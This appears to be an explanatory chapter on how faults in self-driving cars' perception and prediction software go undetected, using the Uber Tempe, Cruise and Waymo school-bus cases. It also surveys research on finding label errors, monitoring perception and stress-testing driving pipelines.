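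But a second limit, meant to prevent jerky driving, let the braking rate rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full 7 m/s². Starting at 45 mph, it would travel about 26 meters in that time and still be going 34 mph. It would need another 16 or 17 meters to stop, for a total of about 42 meters, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at a constant 45 mph.

The system first detected Herzberg at 107 meters, about 65 meters more than the car needed to stop. The software could have taken more than three seconds to determine what she was doing, and the car could still have stopped in time. It took 4.4 seconds, and by then the car was about 22 meters from her.

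The software then held back its braking for one second, which was also by design. Uber called this delay action suppression and used it in emergencies, which its engineers defined as situations in which avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the two limits allowed. During the delay, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no sound or light signaled that the delay had begun. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because the unfinished software sometimes detected dangers that didn't exist and could have made violent maneuvers for no reason.

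If the danger remained afterward, the software braked as hard as it was allowed to only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It would therefore brake hard after an emergency in very few cases, because a car that has driven toward the same obstacle for another second needs even harder braking than before. Braking within the limits could prevent the collision only if the obstacle had moved or the first estimate had been wrong.

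The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Removing the much-discussed delay would, by itself, have helped only a little. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but still increased the braking force slowly, the car would have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. With full braking from that moment, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. Most of the chance to avoid the crash was lost in the earlier seconds, when slowing down modestly would have been enough.

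Slowing down would have given Herzberg time to get out of the car's way, even if the car didn't stop. Volvo's simulations of its own emergency braking system show this. Uber had arranged for that system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to pass, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the system would have performed.

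### Why nothing flagged the problem

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip because its fault messages covered problems like a broken sensor or trouble recording data, and none had occurred. Each stage's output was valid and, as with the Xerox scans, looked normal. "Bicycle" was a permitted label, and a path along the next lane was reasonable for a bicycle. The sign of trouble was the sequence of labels, since no real vehicle turns into a bicycle. The car had no safeguard against such changes, although automatic checks for unstable labels now exist. The tablet beside the operator displayed the route and the car's movement, so she probably couldn't have seen the labels changing even if she had looked.

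The design also didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, though it is less clear how far this explains the wrong labels. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's timeline also links the lack of a pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, however, the NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but never predicted that they would cross the road. If so, it must have failed to recognize Herzberg for another reason. The bicycle at her side may have caused the error, but the investigators don't say.

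Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads outside crosswalks. It trained its operators for this on a closed course, using motorized dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Jaywalking was not a hidden slice, because the people who ran the training had listed it. Yet the goals that the software could assign did not account for it. The site's layout was another hint that pedestrians might cross there. A brick path on the median looked like a walkway, despite signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

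Road experience hadn't exposed the gap either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and none of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian. This record gives little evidence of how the system would behave when a person is in the road, their label keeps changing, and the operator doesn't step in.

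### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it can only soften an impact. It also let braking build up four times as fast, which shortens the stopping distance at 45 mph from about 42 meters to 32. The Volvo's emergency braking now stays on, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system has priority.

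Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path, and it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop even under the old limits.

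This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which change would have saved her. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it had already studied in detail, with all the changes combined and others that the NTSB doesn't list. The new software also labeled her correctly early on, so the replay didn't test whether keeping her past positions would have helped if the label had kept changing. To find out which change mattered, Uber would have had to add them to the old software one at a time, much as Nushi and colleagues corrected the captioning system one stage at a time.

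The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Uber said that removing the delay had not caused more unnecessary hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, and far fewer situations become emergencies.

### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It attributed that failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip and which records showed was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds before impact.

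An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. Four nights later, under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. That estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car would have taken to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed.

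The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing causes. The software's weaknesses fall under Uber's poor risk assessment, since the Board expected an unfinished system to make mistakes and faulted Uber for not guarding against them.

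The operator was in effect the pipeline's last stage, and her performance depended on the earlier stages. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at catching a system's failures when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's engineers could justify the one-second delay only if she was watching, yet the company seldom reviewed the videos from the camera pointed at her. In the fall of 2017, it had removed the second employee from its cars, partly so it could run more cars. After the crash, it brought the second person back and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

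### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Cruise (2024) released an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that just before the impact the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore had her position wrong and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rule for this kind of side impact was to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. An error in its map contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, as in Tempe, and here too the pedestrian's label had come and gone. But Exponent concluded that the label played no part in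 the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the software had in effect lost track of a person who had just been hit a few feet away, and that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

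## Checking driving data for errors that people and models both missed

A short program could have flagged the changing labels in the Tempe crash as a contradiction, without knowing what was in the road. Engineers can look for such contradictions while a car is driving, or afterwards in recorded data, including data that people have already labeled.

### Rules written by hand

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) call this kind of check a model assertion. It is a small function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number above zero when something looks wrong. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need the correct answer, since a fleet of cars records far more images than people could label.

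The researchers wrote four such rules for detecting vehicles, each in 60 lines of code or fewer. For each rule, they checked 50 random flagged cases by hand to see whether the model had really made a mistake.

| Rule | What triggers it | Flags that were real model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object shows up only for a moment | 88% |
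| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | The lidar and camera models disagree | 98% |

With 50 flags per rule, a rule that scores 100% could have a true score of about 94%. Flags are clearly worth following up, but the paper doesn't report what share of all errors the rules caught, so the number they missed is unknown.

The usual alternative is uncertainty sampling, in which people review the outputs the model was least confident about. This can't find high-confidence errors. In a test on traffic video, the rules flagged wrong boxes with confidence as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes. A reviewer starting with the least confident boxes would have reached the most confident of these errors near the end.

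The software can also use a rule to propose corrections. If a car vanishes for one frame, the software can fill in its box using the frames on either side. Training the traffic-video model on such corrections, with no new human labels, raised its detection score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

Hand-written rules are limited because someone has to think of each one and because they need suitable data. The researchers couldn't use the flicker rule on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, because its samples were too far apart, at two per second.

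### Fixy: learning what is usual

Companies that develop self-driving cars pay labeling firms to draw a box around every vehicle and pedestrian in recorded drives. They treat those boxes as ground truth when training and grading models. Auditors check some of the labels, but checking all of them costs too much. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues built Fixy, a program that shows auditors where to look first, and described it in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022). Some of the team worked at Toyota Research Institute, where they had found it hard to write error-checking rules by hand and to rank what those rules flagged.

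Fixy starts by running a trained lidar model on the recording to get a second set of boxes alongside the human-drawn ones. It groups boxes that overlap in the same frame, and links overlapping boxes in successive frames into a track, which is one object's history. It learns from existing labels how common each box volume and speed is for each class of object, such as that 30 mph is common for a car but 300 mph is not. It can also use the number of boxes in an object's track and the object's distance from the car that made the recording.

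The score of a track is the average of the logarithms of these likelihoods. Suppose the model detects a truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic meters and a speed of 2 meters per second. If the likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) ÷ 3 ≈ −1.17

Averaging lets Fixy compare a track of 10 boxes with one of 100. The score is meaningful only for ranking tracks against each other.

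Fixy ranks tracks differently depending on the kind of error. To find objects that people forgot to label, it drops every track that contains a human box and puts the most plausible remaining tracks first. If the model keeps detecting something unlabeled that is the size of a truck and moves like one, the labeler probably missed a truck. To find the model's own mistakes, Fixy replaces each likelihood *p* with 1 − *p*, which puts the least plausible tracks first.

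The team tested the search for forgotten objects on 46 scenes from a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft and on 13 internal scenes. Professional labeling firms had labeled both sets. The team compared the search with a hand-written consistency rule, whose flags were ordered either randomly or by the model's confidence. The table shows how many of the top ten flags were real omissions.

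| Dataset | Fixy | Rule, sorted by confidence | Rule, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 69% | 39% | 32% |
| Internal | 76% | 71% | 49% |

On the internal data, sorting by confidence did nearly as well as Fixy. These percentages are higher than an auditor should expect across a whole dataset. The Lyft figures cover only the 32 of 46 scenes in which the team found errors, and the internal figures come from a scene that had already failed an audit. If every flag in the other 14 Lyft scenes was false, Fixy's 69% would drop to roughly 48%, and the rule's 39% to 27%.

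To learn how much Fixy missed, the team exhaustively searched one 15-second internal scene. It contained 24 objects that people had failed to label, and Fixy's top ten flags for each class included 18 of them. In the internal data, Fixy found a motorcycle that both the labeling firm and Toyota's own auditors had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car and visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

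The search for model errors covered five Lyft scenes. The team first removed everything that the flicker, appear and multibox rules could find. Of Fixy's top ten flags among the rest, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling. The model was up to 95% confident in some of these wrong predictions. In one, the boxes for a truck overlapped from frame to frame, so the truck never flickered, but the boxes changed in a way that real trucks don't.

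When Fixy searches for forgotten labels, it gives higher scores to objects of ordinary size and speed, so auditors reach a real but unusual object last, if at all. If the lidar model didn't detect the object either, there is no track to score.

### Objects that the model missed too

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how often this happens with camera images. They took 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and had people draw new boxes around every visible pedestrian. Other people then judged each box, giving an average of 48 answers per box. By the strictest count, at least 18% of the pedestrians had no label in the original data or a badly placed one.

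The researchers then checked how many of these label errors software could have found. There were 330 errors among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. One detector had drawn boxes around the pedestrians in 186 of these cases, and another in 260. A program that ranks a detector's boxes can't find errors where the detector drew no box, which were 44% of the total for the first detector and 21% for the second. With smaller pedestrians included, the share without a box rose to as much as 66%.

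Rechecking labels can also introduce errors. When people were asked only whether a box showed a pedestrian, their answers added several hundred new ones. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that a cheap correction can add more errors than it removes.

Another approach is to train a program specifically to recognize bad labels. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) does this by damaging good labels on purpose, and its detector beat earlier methods on both simulated and real errors. The researchers trained it on three kinds of damage they chose, so it may do worse on other kinds.

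### Stages that test one another

An auditor can spend hours on a recording, but a moving car has to detect a fault in a fraction of a second and ideally identify the faulty stage. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapt a 1967 theory about computers with several processors so that perception stages test one another. For example, the map stage can reject a GPS position that would put the car in a lake, and the stage that estimates motion from camera images can reject an image that is too dark.

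A working stage is assumed to give correct test results, while a faulty stage may give any result. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the test results are enough to identify all the faulty stages whenever there are at most *t* of them.

Suppose five stages form a ring in which each stage tests the next and stage 5 tests stage 1. At most one stage is faulty, stage 5 fails stage 1, and stage 4 passes stage 5. If stage 5 were faulty, stage 4 would be working and would have failed it. Stage 5 is therefore working, so its test result is correct and stage 1 is faulty.

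With two faults, this reasoning breaks down, because different pairs can produce the same results:

| Test | Result if 1 and 2 are faulty | Result if 1 and 3 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tests 2 | Pass (wrong) | Pass (correct by luck) |
| 2 tests 3 | Fail (wrong) | Fail (correct) |
| 3 tests 4 | Pass (correct) | Pass (correct by luck) |
| 4 tests 5 | Pass (correct) | Pass (correct) |
| 5 tests 1 | Fail (correct) | Fail (correct) |

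The ring is therefore 1-diagnosable. In general, identifying *t* faults requires at least 2*t* + 1 stages, each tested by at least *t* others. The way the tests connect the stages must also meet a further condition.

Antonante and colleagues apply this to an 11-stage example system that works out a car's position, and find that it too can identify only one fault. For three of those stages, comparing three successive moments raises the number of identifiable faults to three. But the theory counts a stage separately at each moment, so a single stage that stays broken throughout counts as three faults and reaches that limit.

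*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) shows that the guarantee depends heavily on how good the tests are. They monitored obstacle detection in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, using 18 tests that compare the outputs of its lidar, camera, radar and the stage that combines them. If every test catches every failure, the theory guarantees correct identification of up to five failures at once. That number falls to three if a test can miss failures only when everything it compares is wrong, and to zero if a test can pass despite any failure. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, according to the paper.

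A monitor can be useful even without a guarantee. In simulated driving, the best method, which accounts for how reliable each test is, correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures. A much simpler rule, which attributes failures to whichever sensor the designers trust least, scored 92.4%. On the easier question of whether anything was wrong, the simple rule scored 89% and the best method 77%, because the best method sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm.

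The researchers also simulated a deer crossing the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so a test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. For the next few meters of the drive, the deer was in view of the camera and the lidar, but neither detected it. Because their outputs matched, the tests passed and the alarm stopped, even though the deer was still ahead. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

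Antonante and colleagues suggest assuming that an obstacle that leaves the radar's view probably still exists. This requires keeping a record of the obstacle, which the software in Tempe discarded each time the label changed. The remedy would not help with a deer that no sensor had detected.

### Monitoring since 2025

Newer research aims to make monitors identify causes more precisely and be more useful after a failure. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault. The method also accounts for the commands that steer the robot, which makes faults easier to detect and tell apart.

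*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) combines a monitor for the system's functions with one for anomalies so that a car can keep operating safely after its perception fails. According to the paper, earlier work on keeping cars running after a failure mostly dealt with conventional control systems and didn't monitor learned perception while the car was driving.

All the tests described so far need outputs that people can read, such as boxes and labels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes rules for systems whose stages exchange embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers. These rules rely on how close two lists are. The paper notes that closeness may not match the distinction a rule is meant to draw, so the monitor could fail to distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. These methods are research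 proposals, and none removes the need for an independent source of information.

### Searching for failures before the drive

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise in a vehicle even though nothing in it has broken, as in Tempe. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about and show that the remaining risk from such scenarios is acceptably low.

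The standard doesn't specify how to find such scenarios. Antonante and colleagues describe its 2019 edition as offering only high-level considerations. Driving until they turn up is impractical because a meaningful demonstration of safety would take billions of miles, and developers would have to start again after every software update.

Adaptive stress testing speeds up the search for failures by looking for likely disturbances that cause them. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a pipeline that detects vehicles with lidar, tracks them, and predicts where they will go. The study added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes. This rain removes some lidar points and creates false ones where the laser hits a drop.

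A search program controls the random numbers that determine the rain effects at each moment. It tries a sequence, checks the pipeline's response, and uses more of its later attempts to extend promising beginnings. More probable sequences score higher, and a scene that ends without a failure incurs a large penalty, so the search favors the most probable rain that still causes a failure. A tracking failure means losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than 2 meters. A prediction failure means that even the best of the five most confident predictions ends more than 15 meters from where the vehicle went.

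Random sampling had the same number of attempts per scene. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Rain per hour | Failures counted | Stress testing | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm | Tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm | Tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm | Prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random sampling took 60, so the smaller gaps between them might shrink if both had equal time. Stress testing's advantage in heavy rain is probably too large to come from the extra time alone.

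Every failure in the first two rows was a tracking failure, because the pipeline can't predict the path of a vehicle it has lost, so the researchers searched separately for prediction failures. In one scene, rain made a car pulling straight ahead at a traffic light appear to be turning into the test car's lane, which could have led to needless hard braking.

A smaller experiment shows the benefit of testing the stages together. The search program could delete lidar points from a single turning car. When it removed 15 points at one moment, the detector still found the car but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction stage then predicted that the car would move in the opposite direction. An attack method that targets only the detector removed 112 points to hide the car altogether.

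Stress testing compares the pipeline's output with human labels, so it can catch errors that all the stages agree on. But it found failures in rain because the researchers chose to simulate rain. Slice discovery, which researchers have tried on chest X-rays, looks for conditions that nobody has listed.

### When the labels are wrong too

Comparing outputs can't reveal an error that all of them share. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that report the same wrong label. Two sensors both missed the deer, and a person and a detector both overlooked some pedestrians in KITTI. Checking outputs against human labels can reveal a shared error only if the labels are right.

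Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found labels that were wrong in a consistent way. A spinning lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, during which a car at highway speed moves 3 meters. Each label has a single time for the whole scan, but the labelers had apparently fitted boxes to points that the lidar captured slightly earlier or later. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, the boxes were up to 2.5 meters out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. The errors grew with speed, and the Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest traffic in that dataset, so the typical error across Argoverse 2 is probably smaller.

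A model trained on labels that misplace cars in one direction would probably learn to misplace them the same way. Its boxes would then match the human ones, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Errors of this size can affect which model looks best. When the researchers randomly shifted the Argoverse 2 test labels by similar distances, a leading detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best. Since the real errors aren't random, the test measures how sensitive the scores are to label errors, and the true ranking of the models is still unknown.

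Justo Miro and colleagues found the errors by using the exact time the lidar captured each point and requiring every box to follow a path that a real vehicle could drive. Like the room sizes that revealed the Xerox scanner's errors, this information didn't depend on the output being checked. Most of the other driving datasets they considered don't include both the capture times and the labeled sequences that the method needs, so the same errors are very hard to detect in them.

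## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: a fault created by a software update

In the fall of 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The buses signal these stops with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo traced the fault to an update that changed one stage of its software. The rule that sent the cars past the buses was older than the update and had not caused this problem before.

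### How the update caused the fault

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the road safety regulator, on December 10, 2025. By issuing a recall, a company officially acknowledges a safety defect. Waymo owns all 3,067 affected cars and had already updated them, so the recall required no further action.

Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of what the company calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This requires predicting what a bus will do, since a car in front of a bus is in its way only if the bus is about to move. On August 20, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it. With this version, the software could classify a Waymo car that had stopped or was slowing for a school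 bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus won't move until the driver closes the door and turns off the signals, so the car had no reason to make room. But making way for a bus is normally good driving, and nothing about the decision looked like a malfunction. This was the same kind of silent failure as the "bicycle" label in Tempe.

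### Why a change in one stage can break another

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summarized this problem as "changing anything changes everything." They were referring mainly to a single learned model, which mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. They also warned about software that uses a model's output but that the model's developers don't track, and about fixed thresholds chosen for an older version of a model.

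Suppose a car is programmed to make way whenever its software puts the chance that a bus driver wants to move at 50% or more. For a stopped school bus, the old prediction model gives 30%. A new model is more accurate across traffic as a whole but gives 60% for this bus, so the car now makes way under the same rule. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its feature uses a threshold like this, or how its two prediction methods compare in accuracy. The new method could easily have been more accurate on average, like the better distance model that made Wu and colleagues' system worse at finding cars.

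This is entanglement between a prediction stage and the stage that acts on its output. Software engineers knew a version of this problem, called a feature interaction, long before machine learning. In telephone networks, call waiting and call forwarding each work well alone, but they conflict when a customer has both and a call arrives while the line is busy, because call waiting should hold the call and call forwarding should send it elsewhere. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that combining learned models raises the same problem in a more severe form. Instead of the specification that usually accompanies an ordinary component, a learned component comes with an average score on test data, and engineers can't predict from that score how it will treat a particular school bus.

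In Waymo's cars, one feature required the car to stay stopped for a school bus and another required it not to block the bus. These could conflict because both controlled whether the car moved. The November fix ranks them, so that making way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with active signals. This is more robust than restoring the old prediction method because it should work whatever the prediction stage outputs. However, the car can apply the rule only if an earlier stage has recognized that the signals are active.

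Kästner and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system as well as its parts. Waymo's engineers could do this by replaying recordings of school bus encounters through each new release before it reaches the road. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local station that its cars have thousands of these encounters every week, according to Blad. Replay suits a parked bus because the bus doesn't react to what the car does. Waymo's recall report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed.

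### How the pattern came to light

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases the new prediction method |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later links to the fault; a Waymo car passes a school bus in Atlanta |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 29 | Austin's school district demands action from Waymo |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
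| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A remote assistant gives a car a wrong answer |
| January 23 | NTSB opens an investigation |
| March 25 | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Both events have the same date, but the descriptions differ enough that they may be separate. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened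 before.

Austin had a more systematic record. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a program picks out likely violations from the footage, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter them, and the district's police decide whether to mail a ticket to the vehicle's owner.

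The district had installed the cameras to catch human drivers, but they also provided ground truth about Waymo's cars that was independent of Waymo's sensors, software and judgment. By late October they had recorded 12 violations by Waymo's cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, which carries an investigation by the Austin station KXAN.

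Waymo also saw that its cars were passing more buses with the stop arm out, and its engineers found the cause in October while analyzing the increase. Koopman argues that the company acted only once the public pressure started. Waymo decided to release the fix one day after the district's letter and two weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation. But its engineers had already found the fault and written the change by then, so the timing doesn't establish whether Koopman is right.

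Cities without such cameras have no comparable count. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that Waymo's cars stopped for school buses as required or that nobody recorded the violations.

### Violations that the update may not explain

By November 20 the Austin district had counted 19 violations. Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the fault, all dated between September 25 and November 14. So at least seven of Austin's violations had another cause, happened before the fault appeared, or did not lead to a citation that Waymo counted. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by January 2026, but their count starts in May 2025, three months before the update.

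In some of the videos that KXAN obtained, the car stops briefly and then drives around the bus, as Waymo's explanation would predict. In others it doesn't stop for the bus at all, or it passes the first of the bus's two stop arms, halts abruptly beside the bus, and then passes the second. Koopman objects that the recall covers only cars that were stopped or stopping, while many of the cars on video never visibly slowed. A car that never slows has probably failed to recognize the signals, or its software has determined that it doesn't need to stop. Either fault would be in a different stage from the one Waymo's explanation describes. Waymo gave a similar explanation for the Atlanta case, telling KXAN that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the car.

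Koopman also speculates that the trouble came from a move to end-to-end learning, but Waymo's recall report mentions only the new prediction method.

### Did the fix work?

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. In a video of one of the five, a car drives on while a student who has just crossed in front of it is still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were clearly not working. The five violations are weak evidence of this, because the latest took place on November 14 and the fix didn't reach the last cars until November 17. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. But Waymo's letter had given the district the false impression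 that the update was already complete.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. On November 24, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient.

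The violations that followed are better evidence because every car had the new software by then. Austin counted five more by mid-January, a little under one per school week, excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. In November, the district had calculated 1.5 per week. The drop fits Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement," but with so few violations it could be partly chance.

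In early December, Waymo and the district held a joint data-collection session. School Transportation News reports that the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars, which gathered data for four hours. Waymo said the purpose was to record various light patterns and conditions. Such data would help the software recognize a bus's signals but would do little to fix a fault in predicting what the bus will do, so the session suggests that Waymo saw recognition as a problem too. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations occurred after the session.

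Violations became rare after January. In early March, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets since August, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported another violation on March 25.

### The remote assistant's wrong answer

The violation of January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

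The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. Remote assistants are employees who give the software information or advice but don't drive the car. Another car passed the bus before the assistant answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

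The car had behaved correctly until the remote assistant answered. The assistant was in effect a later stage of the pipeline, added to catch the software's mistakes, but the answer turned a correct action into a violation. The car relied on a person here, the reverse of a police officer deferring to a face-search system's suggestion. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus, so this violation doesn't show that the November fix had failed.

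The interface made the error dangerous because it sent the car only the assistant's one-word answer. The car could not distinguish a confident answer from a careless one. Waiting unnecessarily would have delayed an empty car by a few seconds, while driving on put children at risk, so a single "no" was a weak reason to move. Waymo could require a second opinion, or have the car keep waiting as long as its cameras detect flashing red lights.

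The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the remote assistant was wrong, and its preliminary report doesn't describe what the assistant could see on the screen or how long the answer took. Almost six weeks before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) about the role of remote assistance at school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote operators.

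### Waymo's safety averages

Waymo responded to the criticism mainly by saying that the fault had caused no collisions and that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Peña also said he was confident that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

We can infer very little from the absence of collisions. Blad cites survey-based estimates of 42 million illegal passes of school buses a year in the US. NHTSA told Fox 7 Austin that vehicles other than the bus struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. These figures imply roughly one death for every 12 million illegal passes. Injuries are more common than deaths, but even reckless drivers could pass a few dozen buses without hitting anyone.

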